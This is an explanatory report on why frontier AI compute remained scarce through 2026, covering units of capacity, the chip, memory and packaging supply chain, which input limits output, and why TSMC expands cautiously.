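# Why frontier AI compute stays scarce, and how its owners choose between selling it and using it

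## What AI compute is and what "scarce" means

AI compute is the capacity to run the calculations needed to build and use artificial intelligence models. Almost all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once and are installed by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common, but Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, called TPU and Trainium. For several years buyers have wanted more of these chips than the industry could supply, even as spending on them broke records, so the companies that own them have had to decide who gets them. Some of those owners rent compute to outside customers but also need it for their own products and research, so they give up rental income when they keep an accelerator for their own use.

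The chips do two main jobs, training and inference. Training makes a model by using thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers against a mass of data. Inference runs the finished model each time a person or program sends it a request. Most accelerators can do either job, so an owner can switch them between the two, though some are now designed more for one. Google sells the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told investors in October 2026 that inference brings in "well over" half of AI revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

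### From chip designer to user

Nvidia designs accelerators and has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one part; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Server builders mount the accelerators in racks, and a cloud provider buys the racks, puts them in a building with power and cooling, and rents out the computing capacity. The biggest providers, in this report mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, as is Meta, which runs data centres on the same scale. Newer firms whose main business is renting out accelerators, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds.

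The frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, come next in the chain, followed by the people and businesses who use those models. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind gets an allotment from its parent company. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and houses a lab, so it stands at several points in the chain. It also rents compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind, and DeepMind cannot use the compute that Anthropic rents. Compute that an owner uses for its own products, models and research is first-party use, and compute it rents or sells to outsiders is third-party use.

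For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates the questions of how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. A company can own more compute than most and still have little available for its own researchers.

### Chips, chip-hours and gigawatts

On the October call, Jassy measured capacity in both chips and power. He said AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year, and described deals for hundreds of megawatts, and for gigawatts, stretching into 2029. Chips are the natural unit for supply because they are what factories ship. Renters pay by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour. Data centre builders have to secure electricity years before anyone knows which chips will go inside, so they count in megawatts and gigawatts.

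Nvidia's B300 is a useful example for converting between the three. It already made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared in early 2026. In its usual server, the GB300, each accelerator and its share of the rest of the server draw 1,944 watts by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 1.14 to account for other computing equipment, which gives about 2.2 kilowatts per accelerator of what engineers call IT power.

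Cooling and electrical losses add to this, and they vary considerably between sites. Epoch AI allows for a whole facility drawing 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power. A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw continuously, and in a separate estimate of the power that all AI chips need, Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that the total is 2.5 times this rating. It based the rule on the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, for which the total works out at about 1.44 times IT power. At 1.44 times IT power, the B300's total draw is about 3.2 kilowatts, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 3.8.

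| What the gigawatt measures | Power per B300 | B300s per gigawatt | Chip-hours per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power only | 2.2 kW | about 450,000 | about 4.0 billion |
| The whole facility | 3.2 kW | about 310,000 | about 2.7 billion |

The last column multiplies the number of chips by the 8,760 hours in a year. The gap between the rows matters because companies often announce gigawatts without saying whether they mean IT power or power for the whole facility. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI put a 90% probability on that meaning IT power and 10% on the whole facility. If it meant the whole facility, OpenAI would have had nearly a third fewer chips, at the ratios in the table.

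Chip counts can also be misleading, because one accelerator may do several times the work of another. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 690,000 of Nvidia's older H100s or about 480,000 GB200s, but the GB200s do nearly 1.8 times as much computing. The same gigawatt would run some 1.15 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which together do less than two-thirds as much computing as the GB200s. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations per second each chip can theoretically perform. The measure is rough because actual performance depends on the software and the task.

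The cost of a chip-hour can also be used to convert spending into a number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on cloud compute and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Dividing the annual spending by the hourly cost, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives a fleet of roughly 210,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's best guess is that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The difference of 4 million comes from an assumption that chips take three months to go from sale to service, not from a count. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million running.

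### Three meanings of scarcity

People who call compute scarce may mean that it is expensive, that buyers cannot get it at the going price, or that nobody can make more of it in time. These are different conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 accelerators and no more can be added this year at any price. At $4 an hour, buyers want exactly 1,000, so compute is expensive but everyone willing to pay that price gets it. At $2, buyers want 1,400, so they are 400 accelerators short and someone has to decide who goes without.

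**Scarce can mean high-priced.** The evidence would be rents well above the cost of buying, housing and running the chip. Price trends alone can mislead. Epoch AI's figures show one-year H100 rentals falling from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, but newer chips were arriving that did the same work with less electricity, and an ageing model gets cheaper even in a tight market. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that shortages of memory and packaging were affecting cloud prices.

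**Demand above supply at the going price** is what economists call a shortage. The best evidence is a customer who offers the listed price and gets nothing. Sold-out notices are weaker evidence, since a concert hall that charges just enough to fill every seat also sells out. In October 2026 Jassy said that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). That alone could happen in a market where only price determines who gets capacity. But Jassy added that AWS always holds some capacity back for on-demand customers, who rent at short notice, instead of committing everything to buyers with long contracts, so AWS also partly decides who gets it. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) recounts that engineers discussing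 the remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary on-demand machines, at AWS and at other providers. These anecdotes are the right kind of evidence for a shortage, but nobody knows how common the experience is.

**"Scarce" can mean a physical limit that no price can lift within a year.** The limit is on the total supply, since a single buyer can nearly always get more compute by outbidding another. Evidence for it would be suppliers who cannot deliver within the year at any price, or buyers who have money but cannot spend it. *Основные облачные вычислительные мощности Amazon забронированы на весь 2027 год* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that makers of memory and of lithography equipment, the machines that print chips, have said they have orders for all of 2027 and beyond in some product lines. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that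 data-centre projects are running into shortages of equipment and labour and waits for permits. The time frame matters because, given several years, money can build factories and power stations.

Published figures often blur the last two meanings. ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies put operational data-centre capacity in 2025 at 8.9 gigawatts and demand at 21.1, and concluded that "Demand is not the issue, but the supply chain is." The 8.9 gigawatts can hardly be everything in operation, since Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so it is presumably capacity that came into service that year. The demand figure is less reliable because it comes without a price, and how much compute people want depends on the price. The bank's list of bottlenecks in labour, equipment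 and power is decent evidence of a physical limit, but the 12-gigawatt gap is a much less reliable measure of the shortage.

### The scarcest input

An accelerator does useful work only when everything it needs has arrived. If one counts each input by the number of accelerators it could support, then

usable capacity = min(chips, memory, packaging, power, finished buildings)

where "min" means the smallest number in the list. "Chips" here are bare processors, before packaging joins them to their memory. Adding the inputs up or averaging them would give the wrong answer, because a surplus of one cannot stand in for a lack of another.

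A hypothetical operator has a 200-megawatt grid connection, enough to power 62,500 B300s at 3.2 kilowatts each. Its suppliers have enough processors for 100,000 B300s and enough memory and packaging for even more. Its finished buildings have room for 80,000.

| Input, in accelerators it could support | At the start | After adding 30,000 chips | After also adding 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
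| Memory | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Packaging | 135,000 | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| Power | 62,500 | 62,500 | 93,750 |
| Finished buildings | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| **Usable capacity** | **62,500** | **62,500** | **80,000** |

The operator could buy the 30,000 extra chips, but without more power they would sit in a warehouse. The shadow price of a chip, meaning what one more would be worth to this operator, is therefore zero. Another 100 megawatts would help, but although that could power 31,250 more accelerators, the buildings have room for only 17,500 of them.

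The rule applies separately to each place and date, so spare power in one region can't run chips waiting in another. It also counts accelerators, which isn't quite the same as counting compute. An operator short of power can still raise output by replacing old chips with new ones. Replacing H100s with GB200s, for example, gives nearly 1.8 times the computing from the same electricity.

Microsoft had a similar problem in the September quarter of 2026. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings) was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Chief financial officer Amy Hood said the figure reflected delays in capacity that Microsoft had expected from outside suppliers, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Her explanation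 leaves open whether power, buildings or equipment caused the delay. A lack of money evidently wasn't the cause, and the lower spending reflected short supply rather than weak demand.

### The position in late 2026

By the end of October 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all said at some point in the year that they were short of capacity, though some had said so more plainly or recently than others. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's Hood told analysts on 28 October. The shortage has lasted longer than the minimum Microsoft's executives expected a year earlier, when they said it would continue until at least June 2026, according to *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025). Amazon's Jassy said on 29 October that customers were "gobbling up" capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026)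 notes that he was speaking to investors worried about how much cash Amazon is burning on AI, so he had good reason to stress demand. Google's plainest statement dates from early 2026, when chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an earnings call, "We've been supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity," as quoted in CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained’*. In October Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, spoke of "extraordinary demand" for TPUs, as Haranas reports. This is a weaker claim, because a seller can have extraordinary demand and still meet it.

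## How an AI accelerator is made, and what limits output

An accelerator starts out on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that carries many copies of the same chip. Each copy is called a die. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after the B300, has two large processor dies, which TSMC makes on its 3nm lines. Beside them sit eight stacks of HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, which hold 288 gigabytes in total. After CoWoS packaging, other firms test the finished accelerator and build it into a rack with 71 more. (Labels such as 3nm and 2nm name generations of manufacturing process. A smaller number means a newer process, not a measurement of anything on the chip.)

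| Step | Main suppliers | Typical time per batch | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | about 4 months | 3 to 5 years for a new factory |
| Memory stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 6 months | about 3 years for a new factory, less to convert a line |
| Packaging | TSMC, with ASE, SPIL, Amkor and Intel as alternatives | 1 to 2 months | 7 to 9 months for equipment, plus a building to put it in |
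| Testing and rack assembly | KYEC and other testers; Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron | 1 to 2 months | usually months |

Based on rough industry norms for batch times, a rack takes about eight to ten months from bare wafer to delivery, with TSMC and the memory makers working in parallel. A rush of orders in October therefore can't raise deliveries before the following summer, even if every factory has spare capacity.

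### Processor dies

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that 3nm chips brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 5nm chips 28% and 2nm chips 8%. The B300 is still made on a 5nm-family process, while Rubin moved to 3nm and AMD chose 2nm for the compute dies of its MI450 series.

TSMC's total revenue for the quarter was $46.7 billion, which gives a rough idea of how many 3nm wafers it ships. Assuming that nine-tenths of revenue came from wafers and that a 3nm wafer sells for $20,000 to $25,000, TSMC was shipping about 185,000 to 230,000 3nm wafers a month. Because both inputs are assumptions, the estimate could easily be off by 25%. AI accelerators get only part of this output, because phone and server processors use the same lines. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026)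 reported that 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity were all still short.

A contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to begin mass production, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Starting with a new process takes longer. TSMC estimates that it will take five to seven years to develop its next one, build the capacity and reach high volume.

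TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3nm, Wei said on the October earnings call, transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*. A new 3nm factory in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and the second Arizona factory should follow in the third quarter. Another in Tainan and one in Japan are due in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to 3nm work, which increases capacity for Rubin but reduces it for the B300, which is made on the 5nm family of lines. It expects annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

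### Why large dies use up so much of a wafer

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some of the wafer always goes to waste at the edge. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, engineers use the approximation

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives the number of dies that would fit with no waste. The subtraction removes the incomplete dies around the rim, which take up a larger share of the wafer when the dies are larger.

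Defects add a second penalty. Specks and printing faults land more or less at random, so a bigger die is likelier to catch one. If *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre, with the die area in the same unit, the simplest model gives

share of dies without a defect = e^(−S × D)

The table uses a defect density of 0.1, which is an illustrative figure and not TSMC's own.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Share without a defect | Good dies per wafer |
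|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 640 | 90% | 579 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 96 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 45% | 29 |

An 800 mm² die is eight times the size of a 100 mm² die, but the wafer yields only a twentieth as many good ones. Large dies also gain the most from reducing defects. Halving the defects would raise the number of good 800 mm² dies by about half, from 29 to 43, but the number of good 100 mm² dies by only about 5%, from 579 to 609.

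The true loss is smaller than this, because designers can build in spare circuits. A full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the data-centre version with 132 switched on, so it can still sell a die with a few bad blocks. The calculations below assume that 70% of large dies are usable, or about 45 per wafer.

Dies can't keep growing because a lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², in one exposure. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the plate that holds the pattern. Rubin's two processor dies are each close to it. To put more computing into one accelerator, Nvidia has to join several dies, which moves some of the problem from making wafers to packaging.

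### Memory stacks and the shortage in PCs and phones

An HBM stack consists of memory dies, up to 12 in Rubin's case, piled on a base die that handles traffic to the processor. Thousands of copper connections run vertically through holes in the silicon. They give each stack of HBM4, the current generation, 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 on a standard PC memory module.

The holes and the circuits that drive so many lines take up area that could have stored data. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one failure can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers bonds successfully 99% of the time, only 89% of stacks work. If HBM needs twice the area per bit of ordinary DDR5 memory and 30% of its silicon fails during production, it uses 2 / 0.7, or nearly three times, as much wafer for each usable bit. Micron gave investors a similar figure in 2024, saying that HBM3E, now the previous generation,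 took about three times the wafer supply of DDR5 to produce the same number of bits.

All of these memory types compete for the same factories. If a memory maker moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, its ordinary output falls by 10%. Those 10 wafers now yield only about as many bits as 3.3 ordinary wafers, so the total supply of bits falls by nearly 7%. At Micron's ratio, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Rubin displace about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Nvidia's rack design also includes up to 54 terabytes of the low-power memory found in phones, or 750 gigabytes for each accelerator. The displaced memory and the low-power memory for one accelerator would together be enough for about 100 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

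In this way, a shortage that began in data centres reached ordinary electronics in 2026. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in February that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter. Micron had already announced that it would close its consumer memory brand, Crucial, to free supply for larger customers. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that rising component prices were hurting consumer and price-sensitive markets. He repeated the point in October.

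TSMC's smartphone revenue was more mixed, falling by 4% in the second quarter and then rising by 10% in the third. But TSMC's most advanced chips go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers can afford higher memory prices, so these figures are weak evidence about cheap phones.

Memory makers can raise HBM output within months by converting existing lines, but this leaves less ordinary memory for those who buy it. Raising total memory output substantially requires new factories. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new Idaho factory would produce its first wafers in mid-2027. It also said it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers.

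### Packaging

In CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. It makes the interposers on round wafers, cuts them apart and mounts each one on a larger base called a substrate. Like the dies, the interposers are rectangles that leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer, but because they are larger, they waste more of it.

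Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is 858 mm², the largest area that can be printed in one exposure. Blackwell parts such as the B300 need an interposer of about 3.3 reticles. Wei said in October that TSMC now makes five-reticle packages in volume and is developing versions of nine and 14 reticles.

| Interposer area | Square packages that fit on a 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 17 |
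| 4 reticles | 14 |
| 5 reticles | 12 |
| 9 reticles | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 3 |

These counts allow for 3 mm of unusable edge but not for saw cuts, and real packages are seldom exactly square, so actual numbers will differ a little. At 14 reticles, about half of the wafer is wasted. TSMC is developing a successor called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, and expects to mass-produce it in the next few years.

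Yield also matters more in packaging than for a bare die, because a bad package can waste two good processors and eight good memory stacks. TSMC has largely solved this problem for current designs. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that CoWoS yields are above 98%. At 14 packages to a wafer, TSMC loses about one package in every three or four wafers. Better yields would add little output, so TSMC has to add packaging lines to make more.

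The press figures for TSMC's CoWoS lines all come from outside the company. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, but it is an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites "market chatter". TSMC's prepared remarks in July and October contain no CoWoS wafer counts to check these against, but they do include a budget for 2026. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion that year, with 10% to 20% of it, or between $6 billion and $13 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That is consistent with a large expansion, but it can't confirm a particular number of wafers.

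The equipment schedule is a better test of the 200,000 figure for 2027. Chen reported on 10 July that suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders and that their lead times were at least seven to nine months. Machines ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and qualify them. The figure is therefore more plausible as a rate for late 2027 than as an average for the year. Although contractors were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new factories, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), equipment lead times had not improved by October, when Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put them at eight months.

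### Testing and racks

Testers check dies before packaging, so that a faulty die doesn't waste the good ones packaged with it, and then check the finished accelerator under load. Testing work has grown as chips draw more power and packages become more complex. 三立新聞網's *CoWoS先進封裝複雜度升 台廠6雄扛單* reports rapid growth at the testing firm KYEC and at the equipment makers Chroma and Hon Precision. Server builders such as Foxconn then put the accelerators into racks with processors, network switches and liquid cooling. These steps can delay a new product, particularly in its first months, but they need neither a chip factory nor machines that only one company makes. None of the main accounts of the 2026 shortage identifies them as its central cause.

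### From packaging wafers to gigawatts

The press figure for the end of 2026 can be turned into a number of accelerators, though several of the assumptions are guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | 130,000 wafers a month | press estimate for the end of 2026 |
| Share used for AI accelerators | 80% | guess; network chips and other processors take the rest |
| Share of rated capacity achieved | 90% | guess, to allow for repairs and product changes |
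| Accelerators per wafer | 14 | a four-reticle package, assumed for Rubin |
| Packaging yield | 98% | Chen's May report |
| Power per accelerator | 3.2 kW | the B300's draw, including the rest of the facility |

The year's output is then

130,000 × 12 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 14 × 0.98 ≈ 15.4 million accelerators

At 3.2 kilowatts each, these accelerators would draw about 49 gigawatts. If the two guessed shares were 60% and 80%, there would be 10.3 million accelerators drawing 33 gigawatts, and at 90% and 95% there would be 18.3 million drawing 59 gigawatts. Even the low case exceeds the roughly 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The true draw per accelerator should be higher than 3.2 kilowatts, because Rubin uses more power than the B300. At 4.3 kilowatts each, the accelerators in the central case would need 66 gigawatts.

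The 130,000 wafers are a rate for the end of 2026, so none of this describes output over the whole year. The table applies the central assumptions to all three press figures.

| CoWoS wafers a month | Accelerators a year | Power for whole facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (end of 2026) | 15.4 million | 49 GW |
| 200,000 (2027) | 23.7 million | 76 GW |
| 260,000 (2028) | 30.8 million | 99 GW |

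The later rows almost certainly overestimate the number of accelerators, because packages are growing. If every accelerator in 2028 used a nine-reticle package, 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month would yield only 11 million accelerators a year, fewer than the 15.4 million in the first row. Total computing power could still rise, because each accelerator would do much more work.

Making the 15.4 million accelerators in the same estimate would require the earlier steps to supply about 57,000 wafers a month, assuming two processor dies per accelerator and 45 usable dies per wafer. That is between a quarter and a third of the estimated 3nm output. The full requirement is larger because this figure excludes the smaller dies in the package and the central processors and network chips elsewhere in the rack.

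Memory requires many more wafers than processors do. Eight stacks of 12 dies make 96 memory dies per accelerator. If each die covers about 120 mm² and 70% survive manufacture and stacking, a wafer provides about 370 usable dies. The memory makers would then need about 330,000 wafers a month, or nearly six for every processor wafer.

### Which step binds in late 2026

TSMC's account of the bottleneck changed during the year. In January it described its wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electric power, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July, asked about competition from Intel's packaging, Wei replied that TSMC's "packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". By September, Chen was reporting shortages of both wafers and packaging. In October Wei still described the gap between supply and demand as large. 郑 reports that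 Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

Outside observers also disagree about what limits output. AsiaAI.FYI expects packaging to remain a significant bottleneck until at least 2028. On the July call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan treated chips as the obvious current shortage and asked whether power and unfinished data centres might come next. In October, Citi's Laura Chen gave a longer list of shortages, including HBM, packaging and the insulating film used in substrates. AsiaAI.FYI has carried a report that Nvidia still faces memory shortages even though Samsung has committed 70% of its memory capacity until 2031.

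Packaging is the most likely limit on accelerator output in late 2026. Wei's July remark is good evidence because he was welcoming a competitor. He said that extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its money, and that would make little sense if TSMC had no more wafers to sell. In November, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that CoWoS was still full and that TSMC was giving priority to accelerators, so makers of server processors were taking their packaging orders to other firms. Packaging is a delicate step, so these customers probably wouldn't use a second supplier if they could get enough from TSMC.

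Price increases are a poor guide to whether CoWoS or memory is the tighter limit, because TSMC deliberately avoids sudden price rises. CoWoS prices reportedly rose about 20%, while ordinary memory was on course to nearly double in price in a single quarter. Wei told investors in July that he envied one memory maker's 86% gross margin but that TSMC's customers could not survive prices four or five times as high. TSMC could therefore be just as short of capacity as the memory makers, despite its smaller price increase.

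When accelerator makers need more HBM, memory companies can shift wafers to it from PC and phone memory, an option TSMC doesn't have with its packaging lines. Much of the memory shortage therefore falls on buyers of PCs and phones, which makes memory more of a limit on the whole electronics industry than on accelerators alone. Nvidia may still not get as much HBM as it wants, because customers must approve each new type of stack and converting production takes time.

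The order of the three limits, packaging, 3nm wafers and memory, could change during 2027. Packaging is the quickest to expand, and the press figures imply growth of more than half in a year. TSMC's first two additional 3nm factories are not due to start production until the first half and the third quarter of 2027. If packaging grows on schedule, 3nm wafers will probably become the tighter limit by the end of the year, particularly if processors for AI agents keep taking up capacity on the same production lines. Memory could become the tightest limit before wafers do if the new memory factories are late.

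### Other packaging firms and the limits that come later

Some of the overflow already goes to specialist firms that package and test chips for others. ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC were all benefiting in July, according to CNA's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠、英特爾受惠訂單外溢* (2026). These firms are running short of capacity too. ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, told shareholders in June that AI demand had suddenly used up all the capacity the company had planned over several years, as DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026) reports. By October orders were spilling over again, to second-tier firms such as OSE and Greatek, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？*. Outside firms can help even if they package no Rubin chips, because TSMC can keep more of its own lines for accelerators if they take over server processors and simpler chips.

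Intel's EMIB technology replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges, buried in the substrate only where two dies exchange data. This avoids the waste of cutting large rectangles from round wafers. The newer EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to the latest memory. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is pitching it for custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon.

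Wei praised EMIB-T cautiously, saying it looked good "according to the newspaper" and that he hoped it would succeed. EMIB-T still needs large substrates, which could also become scarce, and moving a chip designed for CoWoS to Intel takes engineering work. EMIB-T is therefore more likely to help new custom chips than accelerators already in production. TSMC has its own alternatives, but Wei said in July that they needed about another year to mature before volume production, according to CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026).

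With more packaging capacity, wafer supply would again be the main concern, followed by the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced processors and increasingly on memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. In October he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight but said TSMC had prepared by working with toolmakers well in advance.

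An analyst on the July call noted that ASML had just announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028. By October, TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction. Those that make advanced chips will need EUV machines at about the same time as the memory makers' factories. ASML's next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, won't help much before 2030, when TSMC plans to start using them. EUV machines are therefore more likely to limit output from 2028 onward than in 2026, when TSMC could still get more accelerators from its existing wafers by packaging them faster.

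## Why suppliers expand cautiously and how they ration chips

TSMC has to pay for most of a new chip factory years before it sells the first wafer from it. If demand has faded by then, TSMC still bears the cost of the building and machines. Asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he was "very nervous" too. TSMC was about to spend $52 billion to $56 billion, and he said that doing so carelessly would be a "big disaster", according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The money was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029, and would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

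### The newsvendor rule

The standard model of this choice is a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses sales by buying too few and is left with unsold papers by buying too many. For a chipmaker, let *Cu* be the profit lost on each unit it could have sold but didn't have, and *Co* the loss on each idle unit of capacity. Let *F(K)* be the probability that demand is at most *K*.

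Suppose the supplier already has capacity *K* and is considering one more unit. The extra unit earns *Cu* if demand exceeds *K*, and loses *Co* if it doesn't. It is worth adding as long as

Cu × (1 − F(K)) > Co × F(K)

and the supplier should stop where the two sides are equal, which is where

F(K) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

With *Cu* = 1 and *Co* = 3, the supplier builds for the 25th percentile of demand, so there is a 75% chance that demand will exceed capacity. A shortage is then the most likely outcome even though the supplier has chosen sensibly.

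The table applies the rule to a supplier that thinks demand is equally likely to land anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a month.

| Cu : Co | Capacity built | Chance of a shortage | Average unmet demand | Average idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 125,000 | 75% | 28,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 : 1 | 150,000 | 50% | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 3 : 1 | 175,000 | 25% | 3,000 | 28,000 |

### TSMC's margins and its budget

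TSMC's margins differ from those in the first row. In the third quarter of 2026 its gross margin was 66%, so it kept about $66 of every $100 in sales after manufacturing costs. Under the harsh assumption that TSMC would still have to pay the other $34 if the capacity stood idle, *Cu* is 66 and *Co* is 34. TSMC should then build for the 66th percentile of demand, which would leave it short about one time in three. Yet on the January call, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, said TSMC had been unable to meet AI customers' demand since 2024.

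Bad luck could explain that, since few people in 2022 foresaw the AI boom. But the simple calculation also leaves out two effects that matter a lot to a company with few rivals. Customers who can't get wafers this year may wait for them, so TSMC loses less than the full profit on a missed sale. And spare capacity would give customers a reason to bargain over every wafer, including the ones TSMC would sell anyway. If five idle units in every hundred let customers get 5% off the other 95, each idle unit would cost TSMC another $95.

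| Assumption | Cu | Co | Build for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins alone | 66 | 34 | 66th percentile |
| Half the missed profit comes back later | 33 | 34 | 49th percentile |
| Idle capacity also lowers prices by 5% | 66 | 129 | 34th percentile |
| Both | 33 | 129 | 20th percentile |

The 5% and the half are invented, but TSMC's caution is hard to justify unless the real figures are similar. Finance chief Wendell Huang came close to saying so in January, when he credited TSMC's profitability partly to high utilisation, which he attributed to strong demand and disciplined capacity planning. New capacity also earns below-average margins at first. TSMC began 3nm production in late 2022, but TSMC (2026) told investors in April that it expected the process to reach the company's average margin only in the second half of 2026.

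TSMC is expanding roughly in line with its sales and isn't betting much more on future growth than before. It spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, according to Longport. In April it moved its 2026 spending forecast to the top of January's range, and in July it raised the forecast to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October it kept that budget but raised its sales growth forecast to 44%, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The midpoint of the budget is 52% above 2025's spending. But sales should also rise, to about $176 billion in 2026, based on TSMC's reported quarters and its forecast for the last one. Capital spending would then be about 35% of sales, compared with about 33% in 2025.

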